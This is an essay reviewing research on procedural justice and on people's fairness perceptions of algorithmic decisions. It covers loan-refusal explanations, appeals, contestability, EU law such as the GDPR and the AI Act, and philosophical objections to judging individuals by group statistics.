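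The most demanding test is to change how an authority behaves and see whether people's views of it change. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that there were too few rigorous studies to tell whether procedural justice in policing affects attitudes or reduces crime. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) then reported a randomised trial in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The trial assigned half of 40 high-crime street segments in each city to officers with 40 hours of training in voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives, and the other half to officers with only a short course on patrolling such places.

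The training changed the officers' conduct. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along on 129 shifts and scored their encounters with the public. Trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher overall, a small to moderate difference, and behaved disrespectfully much less often. They also made many fewer arrests, and crime incidents on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets. Residents there were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in how procedurally just or legitimate residents thought the police were, even though they used one-tailed tests, which make an improvement easier to detect.

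The trial does not refute the theory, because its surveys covered households on the streets studied whether or not anyone in them had met a trained officer, and trained officers accounted for only about half to three-fifths of police time at their sites. Residents may have noticed less harassment without changing their view of the police as an institution. That would still count against the hope that treating people more politely will quickly repair an authority's standing.

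Pooled results are no clearer on legitimacy. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review of 28 studies of police training that drew on at least one principle of procedural justice. Members of the public who dealt with trained officers had higher odds of reporting fair treatment (by a factor of 1.47), cooperating (1.62) and being satisfied (1.75). The factor for perceived legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant. This evidence is too thin to show whether the training raises perceived legitimacy. NCJA's *How Can U.S. Police Departments Earn More Public Legitimacy* reports that a National Academies panel thought a single programme unlikely to be enough, because legitimacy also depends on whether the police are effective, lawful and fair in whom they serve.

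### Neutral machines

Most of this research concerns people who faced a judge, a police officer or a manager. Compared with human decisions, automated ones have an advantage in neutrality but disadvantages in other aspects of treatment. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that, if nobody programmed them to be biased, computers might make law seem more impartial because they "will give the same result on the same facts". But a model that learns from past decisions can pick up bias without anyone intending it, and then apply it consistently.

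Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people see this in a loan case much like the invented one. Each of 267 participants read about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan after an algorithm assessed the application. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants then rated the fairness of the information and of the procedure on scales from −3 to 3.

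Some participants wrote that they liked the automated process because it treated everyone the same way (44 of them) or removed human bias (39). Explanations made the process seem more consistent, possibly because they showed that the bank weighed the same factors for every customer. Adding a human check slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias. These patterns came from exploratory tests, but they suggest that machines have an advantage, and that adding people to the process has a drawback its advocates rarely mention.

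Neutrality also requires that the facts be relevant, and consistency did not ensure this. Participants thought the bank's criteria, such as income, education and number of dependants, were less suitable for a holiday loan than for a house loan, although the bank used the same ones for both. Seventeen wrote that the bank should consider individual circumstances. This conflicts with holding everyone to the same standard, unless someone decides in advance which circumstances matter.

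### Appeals and hearings

Explanations made participants in the loan study rate the information as much fairer, and the right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. The check by an employee had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about seven to one. In the court experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, by contrast, human review eliminated the gap between people and machines. The settings differed, and the bank's employee saw only the low-confidence cases, so Kim could not know whether anyone had looked at the file.

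Participants' overall sense of fairness was also more closely tied to their ratings of the procedure (coefficient 0.87) than to their ratings of the information (0.27). This gives only partial support to the view that treatment matters more than reasons, because participants gave all of these ratings in one sitting, and people who already dislike a decision tend to rate everything lower.

Yurrita and colleagues compared two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the other, a new human reviewer would make a fresh decision using the original information. The instrumental account suggests that the chance to add information should matter more, while the relational account suggests that a person's attention should. The two appeals raised perceived procedural fairness by similar amounts. Participants rated the human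 reviewer higher on ethics, though this again came from an exploratory test.

Neither appeal made participants feel that Kim had much of a voice. The mean rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to add information, and −0.65 with a human reviewer. Ratings for influence over the outcome also stayed below −1 in all conditions. Appeals mainly persuaded people that the bank could correct a mistake. An appeal gives people their say only after a refusal, and in the goal-setting experiment, having a say after the decision was less valuable than having it before. A bank that wanted applicants to feel heard would probably have to ask them something before it decided.

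Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested the effect of a hearing before the decision. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who loses his case in one of three settings: a claim for a refund on a $2,500 camera, a request for bail, or sentencing for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm decides, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning is either easy to follow or too complex to describe. If the algorithm decides after a hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words and assesses his credibility and emotions. Their second experiment repeated the bail case with 5,086 people.

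The table gives the effect of each feature on how fair people thought the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing raised fairness ratings even when an algorithm made the decision. In the bail experiment, the gain was 0.36 points with a human judge and 0.23 with an algorithm, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The combined gains from a hearing and clear reasoning nearly equaled the penalty for using an algorithm, so an algorithm that offered both would seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who offered both would still seem much fairer than either.

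This design also measures the effects of voice and intelligible reasoning on one scale, and the two effects are the same size. That counts against the view that either reasons or treatment alone can explain people's reactions. However, John could work out the reasoning in these cases from a flowchart but did not get a letter applying the rule to him, so the results are only loosely comparable to the much larger gains that Henning and Langenbach found from individual reasons.

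The researchers then asked why people preferred the human judge. They estimated that only 2% of the gap arose because people thought John had less of a voice before the algorithm, and 12% because they thought it understood his perspective less well. They attributed 27% to doubts about its thoroughness and 29% to doubts about its accuracy. The participants had read that both kinds of decision-maker were highly accurate, but evidently many did not believe this about the algorithm. A hearing can make a machine seem fairer even though the lack of a human listener is not the main reason people distrust it. These estimates assume that, beyond the general trust in legal authorities for which the researchers adjusted, no hidden trait affected both a participant's view of the judge and the fairness rating. Chen and colleagues describe this assumption as strong and impossible to verify.

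People may also give a hearing before a machine more credit than it deserves. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication lets each party participate in a particular way, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, then on Fuller's account a party's participation is empty, whatever she feels about it. A credit-scoring model clearly fails this standard because it accepts only values for a fixed set of features. An applicant's explanation about a stay in hospital can affect her score only if somebody has built a feature for it.

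Language models are a harder case because they can ask follow-up questions and take unexpected answers into account. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used one to conduct 45-minute spoken interviews about people's lives and their views on employment policies. They then showed participants a map of everyone's predicted positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, the map increased perceived legitimacy and trust. This suggests that people accept losing more readily when they can see what others' experiences contributed. But the experiment dealt with policies for a whole society, so it does not show how someone would react to a personal refusal after such an interview.

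### Respect from a machine

Respect is the least tested element for automated decisions. Binns and colleagues left interpersonal justice out of their ratings, and so did Yurrita and colleagues. Some evidence suggests that people would respond to a courteous machine. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated a computer more gently when that same computer asked for the rating, and responded more favorably to programs that flattered them. If courtesy alone produces the effect, a lender can add it at almost no cost.

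On Lind and Tyler's theory, though, courtesy matters because it shows how the authority regards a person. A judge who listens patiently to a poor defendant has chosen to give that person time. An applicant who realises that a program thanks everyone automatically should learn very little from its thanks. She might reasonably look at the lender's choices instead, such as whether it pays someone to answer the telephone. In the loan study, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not the bank already had employees checking decisions, and 47 wanted applicants to be able to discuss their case with a person, who might show some compassion. Another 47 valued the speed of a process without people, so a bank cannot fully satisfy both groups with one procedure.

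Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision and their weights, and ten objected to any use of an AI system. The bank's appeals could correct Kim's data or put a person in charge of the file, but they did not change the loan criteria.

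## The view that affected people need justifications and grounds to object

According to a third view, truthful explanations often fail because they cover how a system produced its output, while the affected person wants to know why the decision is right and what she can do about it. The bank in the loan study could have published the exact weight of every criterion and still left Kim wondering why the number of dependants should count at all. People who hold this view want institutions to justify their decisions and provide evidence that affected people can use to object.

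### What people asked about

Binns and colleagues studied what people wonder about when they are given an explanation. They invited 19 people in a small British city to a laboratory and asked each of them to think aloud about 15 invented cases involving a loan, a promotion, car insurance, a frozen bank account or an overbooked flight. Every case ended badly for the person involved, since people are most likely to want reasons after bad news. Most cases came with one of the four styles of explanation, and some came with none.

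Some comments were about how the system worked. Participants tried to reconstruct its reasoning, and they were fairly content when it resembled their own. One participant accepted that a young man should pay more for car insurance because young men have more accidents. When they could not follow its reasoning, some concluded that the system was making things up.

But many comments were about things the explanations did not cover. One participant did not understand why a cut-off was set where it was. Another agreed that debts were relevant to a loan but thought deducting seven points for them was disproportionate. A third wanted to know why a past borrower had stopped repaying, since he might have become terminally ill.

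Participants also cared whether the person could have acted differently. One thought it fair to refuse a man who earned too little, and liked that the lender had told him £2,000 more income or a smaller loan would have changed the result. Another thought a woman had not deserved her result, because it had not come from any poor decision she had made.

Participants also raised objections that no explanation would have resolved. They complained of indignity and of having no chance to negotiate, and several rejected statistical inference about individuals altogether. The ratings could not capture the complaint about negotiation because the researchers had dropped the standard question about voice. An explanation without a justification leaves people in roughly the position of one participant, who called a decision unfair but understandable from the business's point of view.

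Binns and colleagues then ran two online studies. In the larger one, 325 people each rated 12 cases. Four groups of 65 each saw a single style of explanation, and a fifth saw none. With a few exceptions, the style people saw had little effect on how fair or deserved they thought the decisions were. In the smaller study, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, with each company giving a different style of explanation. When participants could compare styles, style affected their judgments, and case-based explanations did worst, most consistently against counterfactual ones.

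A refused applicant usually gets one letter, so the larger study is probably closer to her situation. Its result also fits the German experiment, in which causal and counterfactual letters did about equally well. Binns and colleagues suggest that participants may have got used to a repeated style. Participants may also have held firm views about which facts a decision should use, and those facts stayed the same whatever the style. The ratings give some support to this second explanation. Finding the factors appropriate correlated at 0.60 with finding the process fair, while understanding the process correlated at only 0.40 with finding it fair and 0.36 with thinking that the person deserved the outcome. The cases were invented, though, and the researchers wrote the explanations rather than taking them from a working model.

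### Reasons for the rule

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that such reactions are to be expected. People see a system that decides about them as an instrument of the institution behind it, so they ask about its purposes and values as well as its workings. Similarly, few people want a record of a human official's thoughts, but they do want to know whether the official can defend the decision.

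Their main example is a system that the Austrian employment agency, the AMS, planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, so that job counsellors could decide what support to give them. A jobseeker could learn from a list of weights which facts had lowered her rating, but not whether a wrong rating might harm her or which principles the agency had tried to follow. Kolářová and Schmude drafted an information sheet on each question. The sheet on harm sets out arguments on both sides, and the other lists the agency's own ethical principles. They want such sheets to be open to challenge and to suit the person reading them. They also distinguish justifications of a single decision from justifications of the whole system.

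A list of principles is only the agency's account of itself. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency met its principles in practice. This seems essential, since a careless agency could otherwise print the same list as a careful one.

The lender could justify its 15% limit on default risk to the £5,000 applicant in a few lines. Suppose it earns about £600 on such a loan when the borrower repays and loses about £3,400 when she defaults. Out of 100 loans with a 15% risk, 85 would earn it £51,000 and 15 would cost it £51,000, so it would break even. At the applicant's 20% risk, 80 loans would earn £48,000 and 20 would cost £68,000. None of her four letters contains such a justification. If one did, she could ask whether the £3,400 figure is accurate, why the lender refuses riskier borrowers instead of charging them more, or whether profit should decide the matter at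 all.

Justifying the limit still would not justify the use of her occupation. The lender may know only that hotel and restaurant workers defaulted more often in its records, not why. In *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on governments' use of algorithms, Pamuk treats this as a general problem, because the people who run a system may understand the patterns it relies on no better than anyone else. Pamuk therefore wants officials to focus on justifying the system's aim, how well its makers trained it for that aim, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. A lender held to this standard would have to defend predicting default as its aim and account for how its model affects hotel workers' access to credit.

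The choice of a model's aim can do a lot of damage. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of health costs, which may be a poor stand-in for health needs. They also restrict justification to the use of a model for everyone it affects, and say that the responsible experts and institutions have to establish it because ordinary people cannot test a model's reliability. Kolářová and Schmude largely agree on this point, and warn that a system of individual complaints can become like cookie banners, where people click away their rights because exercising them is tedious.

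There is less evidence that justifications make people more willing to accept bad news. Kolářová and Schmude's position paper includes no experiment. It cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which a community helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, including how much weight it gave to values such as access to food or travel time. People became more accepting even of decisions that favoured another destination. But they had helped design the algorithm, so having a voice may have mattered more than any justification they received. Kolářová and Schmude also expect acceptance to rise only among people who share the institution's values. An applicant who learns that profit set the limit might well think less of the lender, but the justification would still have given her a better basis for judging.

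Institutions can also make up justifications after a decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, explains that American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later. No such rule applies to the hypothetical lender, which could have copied its limit from a competitor and done the arithmetic to justify it only after the first complaint.

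### Three complaints and four explanations

Reasons for a rule are little use to someone who thinks the lender misapplied it. She needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Huang and Grote contrast this with recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct, while someone contesting it thinks it contains a mistake or an injustice. Huang and Grote consider information good enough for contesting if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that the institution ought to review the case, even if it doesn't prove that the decision must change.

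Suppose the £5,000 applicant has three complaints. The lender's records list her debts as £6,000, but she has paid off half. Her one late payment happened while she was in hospital. She also thinks her occupation should not count.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) worked out mathematically what explanations can prove in cases like hers. They paired three explanation methods with common-sense expectations that an explanation might contradict, assumed the expectation was right, and derived what followed.

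LIME, a widely used method for input-influence explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show roughly how each factor affects the model's output for people similar to the applicant. Suppose the weights imply that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which she would reasonably think absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if she is right and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, then the model gives a wrong probability for someone similar to her, though its 20% for her could still be accurate. The fit is close enough when the sum's average squared error is smaller than the variation that the loan amount alone produces in the sum.

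The weights barely help her with her complaints. The list includes a late payment, so she would notice if the lender had confused her with someone of the same name who paid late. But it shows only that her debts added five points, so she can't tell that the lender has the wrong amount. The hospital isn't on the list. She does learn that her occupation counted, which she might never have guessed, but not why.

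The counterfactual letter exposes the out-of-date debts only by luck. The lender could just as truthfully have written that it would have approved a shorter loan, and the applicant would have suspected nothing. Huang and Grote describe the same problem with a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the mistake if the bank happened to tell her which ratio it would have accepted. Clerical errors are more or less random, so no procedure for choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick the one that reveals the mistake. It would be simpler to show an applicant her record and ask her to check it.

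A counterfactual can also make a decision look arbitrary, because it shows that a very similar applicant would have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the expectation that lenders should treat very similar people alike, which doesn't always hold. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the adult can legally sign. Where the expectation does hold, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the mistake may be accepting the imaginary applicant with £3,000 of debts rather than refusing the real one.

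Counterfactuals are strongest as evidence of discrimination. If an employer would have interviewed a man had he been white and otherwise the same, he has a case. But that counterfactual can be hard to obtain. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. Methods that look for the smallest change would report the year of experience, and so would an employer who wanted to hide discrimination.

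Even an honest employer would have to check many combinations of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With two suspect characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. The right counterfactual may also not give someone enough grounds to object. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and did not affect his work.

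Anchors, the third method that Freiesleben and colleagues examined, produces a rule that is nearly sufficient for the decision. The £5,000 applicant might read: "We refuse almost every applicant like you who owes more than £5,000 and wants more than three years to repay." She owes £3,000, so she would notice that the record of her debt was outdated. She would also learn that neither the late payment nor her occupation had made the difference, so she could drop those complaints, at least as reasons for reversing this refusal. The rule also comes closest to giving her something to argue with. She might object that her long employment should be enough to get the loan. But Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that when a common-sense rule conflicts with an anchor, this again proves only that the model is wrong about some case similar to hers, and many common-sense rules are wrong. For example,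 people often think that a high salary should guarantee a loan, though large debts can outweigh it.

The case-based letter about a similar customer who defaulted gives her the fewest grounds to object. She might notice that the lender had her debts wrong if the letter included the other customer's figures and described them as almost the same as hers. Otherwise she can only reply that she is a different person, as a participant did in the laboratory study by Binns and colleagues. The lender can answer that it never predicted she would default, only that she was riskier than it allows. This may be one reason case-based explanations did so badly in the comparison. A similar customer whom the lender had accepted would be much more useful to her, because she could ask why it treated the two of them differently. Freiesleben and colleagues mention that citing real people raises privacy concerns.

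### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Most models make some mistakes, so a rejected applicant proves little by showing that the lender's model does. Freiesleben and colleagues looked for evidence that should change a lender's mind by its own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but nobody can observe that in advance, so it accepts anyone whose risk of default, given certain facts about them, is at most 15%. By this standard, it was wrong to reject the applicant if the true risk for people with her facts is 15% or less, or if it had her facts wrong.

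The outdated debt figure is the simplest case. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders show people the data they used and let them run the model on corrected values. With debts of £3,000, the model gives the applicant a risk of 14%. If she can prove that she owes £3,000, the lender has to approve the loan or cast doubt on its own model.

The hospital stay is a harder case because the model has no input for it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue from the principle that decisions should use all the available evidence, and recommend letting people submit facts the model left out. The applicant, rather than the decision-maker, then has to explain why the new fact should lower her risk. They also offer a proof that the best possible decisions based on more evidence contain no more mistakes, on average, than the best possible decisions based on less.

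With a limit as low as 15%, that guarantee has to concern the lender's costs, not the number of mistakes. Suppose that 100 applicants look alike and have a 14% risk of default. The lender accepts them all, and 14 default. With extra evidence, it can divide them into 50 with a risk of 8% and 50 with a risk of 20%, and it refuses the riskier half. This avoids ten defaults, saving £34,000, but loses £24,000 of profit from the 40 people refused who would have repaid. The lender is £10,000 better off, but its mistakes rise from 14 to 44, made up of 4 defaults and 40 refusals of people who would have repaid. Extra evidence can therefore help one applicant with a hospital letter and still be bad for applicants as a group.

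The last kind of evidence concerns the model itself. Developers make many choices that could easily have been different, down to the random numbers that start the training, and equally accurate models can disagree about an individual. Suppose the lender trained 100 such models, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would accept her. If she should be refused, 40 models are wrong about her, and if she should be accepted, 60 are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of being wrong. This doesn't prove that the lender should have accepted her, but it makes it hard to insist that she was clearly too risky. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should tell people how much such models disagree about them. Even if all 100 models agreed, that would prove little, since they could share the same mistake.

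Huang and Grote also want people to put their own questions to the model. A jobseeker could ask what would have happened with a better test score, and then with a different ethnicity. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the institution. But the number of questions has to be limited, because with enough of them somebody could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People also may not know what to ask, much as a patient with headaches may not know which of her habits matter.

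Huang and Grote illustrate this with Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. To object on these grounds, he has to know about diet, anaemia and his own illness, and connect them. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who can help people do this. They admit that the costs may be high, and that it can seem odd to demand this of algorithms when human decision-makers seldom have to provide anything similar. Freiesleben and colleagues are stricter. They doubt that an institution should automate a decision if it can't give people enough support to challenge it.

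None of this helps with the complaint about occupation. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold decision-makers to their own principles without asking whether those principles are good. If the lender accepts occupation as a factor, and occupation does predict default, the applicant has no error to point to. She has to challenge the rule itself, and she might do better with other people than alone. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, who distinguished individual from collective challenges, and courts from other channels. The experts also stressed that explanations and appeals are ineffective when the policy behind a system reflects the wrong values.

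### The reply that counterfactuals help people act

Many refused applicants don't want to contest the decision. They think the lender is probably right about them, and they want to know what to change. The counterfactual letter serves them very well, and its defenders can fairly say that critics fault it for failing to do something it was not meant to do. It is easy to produce, even for a model whose workings nobody understands, and easy to follow. Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently at some point between the ages of five and twelve.

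Philosophers have given this practical benefit a moral basis. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if they can foresee and overcome setbacks. Someone who knows she needs to clear £3,000 of debt can plan to buy a car next year, which may help her get a better job. Others argue that such advice gives people real options, provided it suits their circumstances.

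A counterfactual doesn't tell the applicant how to make the change it describes. It may also treat her income and savings as separate, though one usually affects the other. These problems are serious but can be partly fixed, for example with methods that search for feasible actions and take their side effects into account.

Pamuk's objection would apply even to flawless advice. Following a counterfactual lets an applicant do something she could not do before, but she has to take it on trust because she does not know the reasons behind it or what other routes the institution left out. Whoever chooses the counterfactual therefore gains some power over how she lives. Pamuk imagines an agency whose model has rated a child as high risk telling the parents what to change. It might tell them to be on time for appointments, but also to move house or give up alcohol. Parents who want to keep their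 child would have little choice but to comply, whether or not the advice made sense to them. Such advice also implies that the parents are at fault, and each family that follows it makes the model look more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

This objection is stronger the more the institution controls. Parents can't take their case to a competing child protection agency, but the £5,000 applicant can ignore her lender's advice and apply to another lender, unless most lenders use similar models. Pamuk also concedes that a correct counterfactual does increase what a person can achieve.

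Huang and Grote raise the more practical difficulty that the two purposes call for different counterfactuals. Someone who wants to succeed next time needs to hear about things she can change, such as her debts, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to hear about things she mostly can't change, such as her age or ethnicity. A lender that sends only one counterfactual has to choose which purpose to serve. Most research on counterfactual explanations has been about helping people succeed next time.

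### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Binns and colleagues chose their four styles as plausible ways to provide it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that the law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

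The text of Article 22 does not mention a right to an explanation. That right appears in Recital 71, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation, and lawyers have disputed its legal force for years. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that France and Hungary wrote such a right into their own law. It also quotes guidance from the group of European data protection authorities that met before the GDPR took effect. In the guidance's example, a lender that refuses a loan because of a credit score should be able to explain the score and its rationale. The lender should add that scoring helps it lend fairly and responsibly, and that it tests its methods regularly. These added statements are a justification, though a rather self-congratulatory one.

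The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened these rights. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, it read "decision" broadly enough to cover credit scoring. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 entitled her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

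Legal experts are less sure that current methods are adequate. State and colleagues asked nine of them to imagine advising a bank that used a model to refuse loans, and to judge several kinds of explanation under the GDPR. Each expert saw only some of the explanations. Six judged counterfactual explanations, and a small majority thought them suitable for contesting a decision, since a customer could check her data and see what to improve. But they mostly thought them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. The experts thought SHAP weights were even worse for this purpose. They wanted much the same from an explanation whether or not the refused customer was truly a bad risk. One said that what mattered was how the model worked, whatever the outcome. The sample is too small to show what a court would decide, but the results agree with the mathematical argument that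 explanations alone give people little basis for overturning a decision.

As Brandes notes, Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also gives people the right to ask, after certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems, what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right matters most when an employee makes the final decision with a model's help, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. Article 86 does not require the institution to show that its use of the system is right.

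It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. AI systems that assess loan applications, analyse CVs or mark exams count as high-risk, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed the main duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives the exact date as 2 December 2027 and says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and a lender could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

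Experience with another EU law suggests that a duty to give reasons can produce very thin ones. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove content or restrict accounts, and to file a version in a public database. Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model code them, and checked its work. In 18 of the statements, the platform had written nothing in its own words about why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and the notices users received may have been fuller than the filed versions.

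## The view that people should not be judged by group statistics

The £5,000 applicant could still object to the use of her occupation after a perfect appeal. Suppose her debts really were £6,000, and the lender read her hospital letter, rechecked its model and still put her risk at 20%. She could reply that the 20 borrowers who defaulted were other people, and that she has done nothing to deserve a refusal because of them. Her objection is to group-based statistical reasoning, which means judging a person by how often something was true of other people who share their features. No explanation could answer it, because a truthful one would only confirm that the lender judged her this way.

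*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) finds the idea behind her objection in Aristotle, who thought that some questions about human behaviour could not be settled in general terms. German lawyers call the idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes judging people by group statistics wrong, and a survey of how people feel about such judgements could not decide that.

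### A right to be treated as an individual

An employer might pass over an ambitious young woman because women of her age more often leave to raise children. In *Differences that make a difference*, such a woman protests, "Don't judge me by my group!" Her demand is harder to turn into a principle than it looks. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) considers the simplest version, that nobody should judge anyone by group membership, and offers a counterexample. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket sees someone in a uniform and expects an employee who will help. The child does nothing wrong in judging the stranger by group membership.

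The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a definition that avoids this result. On his account, treating someone as an individual means considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. The lost child passes this test because no other information was available. A lender that knew about the applicant's hospital stay and ignored it would fail, but one that weighed everything it could reasonably learn and still refused her would pass. Lippert-Rasmussen does not think that failing the test is wrong in itself, since he explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does. Beeghly adds that the definition cannot explain why we owe such treatment to people in particular, since someone who misjudges a cup in her cupboard by ignoring available information makes the same mistake without wronging the cup.

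In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) bases this duty on autonomy, meaning that people partly make their own lives through their choices. On his account, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has shaped her life, and must not predict her choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them.

Eidelson (2020), in the *Yale Law Journal*, distinguishes the duty to treat people as individuals from the habit of deciding case by case. A town that tests every dog for aggression, instead of banning certain breeds, treats each dog as an individual in an ordinary sense, but nobody thinks it respects the dogs' autonomy. His clearest human example is a job applicant whom an employer rejects over an old conviction despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The employer may have made a bad prediction, but it has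 also treated the applicant's efforts to change as if they did not matter.

The £5,000 applicant could use this argument if, say, the lender ignored that she had steadily paid down her debts for three years. She could not use it to make the lender disregard her occupation, because Eidelson's account requires decision-makers to consider more about a person, not to leave anything out. So the two most developed accounts of the right allow group statistics, provided that they do not replace what the decision-maker could learn about the person herself.

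### Thomson's taxi

A stronger argument against bare statistics comes from the law of evidence. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines a Mrs Smith who swerves to avoid a taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She could not see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab ran 60% of the taxis on the road that night. American civil courts require only that a claim be more probable than not, and the 60% probability that the taxi was Red Cab's meets that standard. Yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay, and as Ross notes, psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments.

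Thomson suspects that people feel the lack of a causal connection between the evidence and the fact in question. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain the accident. The share of red taxis in town neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

The missing connection does not make the evidence less reliable, since an eyewitness in the dark might well be right less than 60% of the time. Thomson uses a lottery to explain why the connection matters. Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, so Alfred is entitled to be 95% sure that Bert will lose. But Alfred doesn't know that Bert will lose, and if he turns out to be right, he was lucky. Someone who knew that the seller had torn up all Bert's ticket stubs before the draw would have a reason that guaranteed the result.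 A court that holds someone liable on numbers alone can likewise be right only by luck, and Thomson has considerable sympathy with the view that imposing liability this way is unjust. The more a person stands to lose from a mistake, the surer the court must be that it has such a guarantee.

Critics often answer that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since people trust eyewitnesses only because eyewitnesses are usually right. Thomson can accept this, because statistics may support the belief that a causal connection exists, and sometimes they indicate one directly. For example, if a firm's workforce differs greatly in racial makeup from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the disparity and the rejection of a particular black applicant.

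Thomson wrote about responsibility for things that have already happened. The £5,000 applicant has not defaulted, so evidence about her can only point to possible causes of a default, not to its effects. Her debts pass this test, because large repayments can cause people to run out of money. Her late payment would pass if it came from careless budgeting, but it came from a hospital stay. It is unclear whether her occupation passes, because the lender does not know why hotel workers default more often. Thomson's distinction therefore gives the applicant a principled reason to object to one factor and not another, which neither version of the right to be treated as an individual did.

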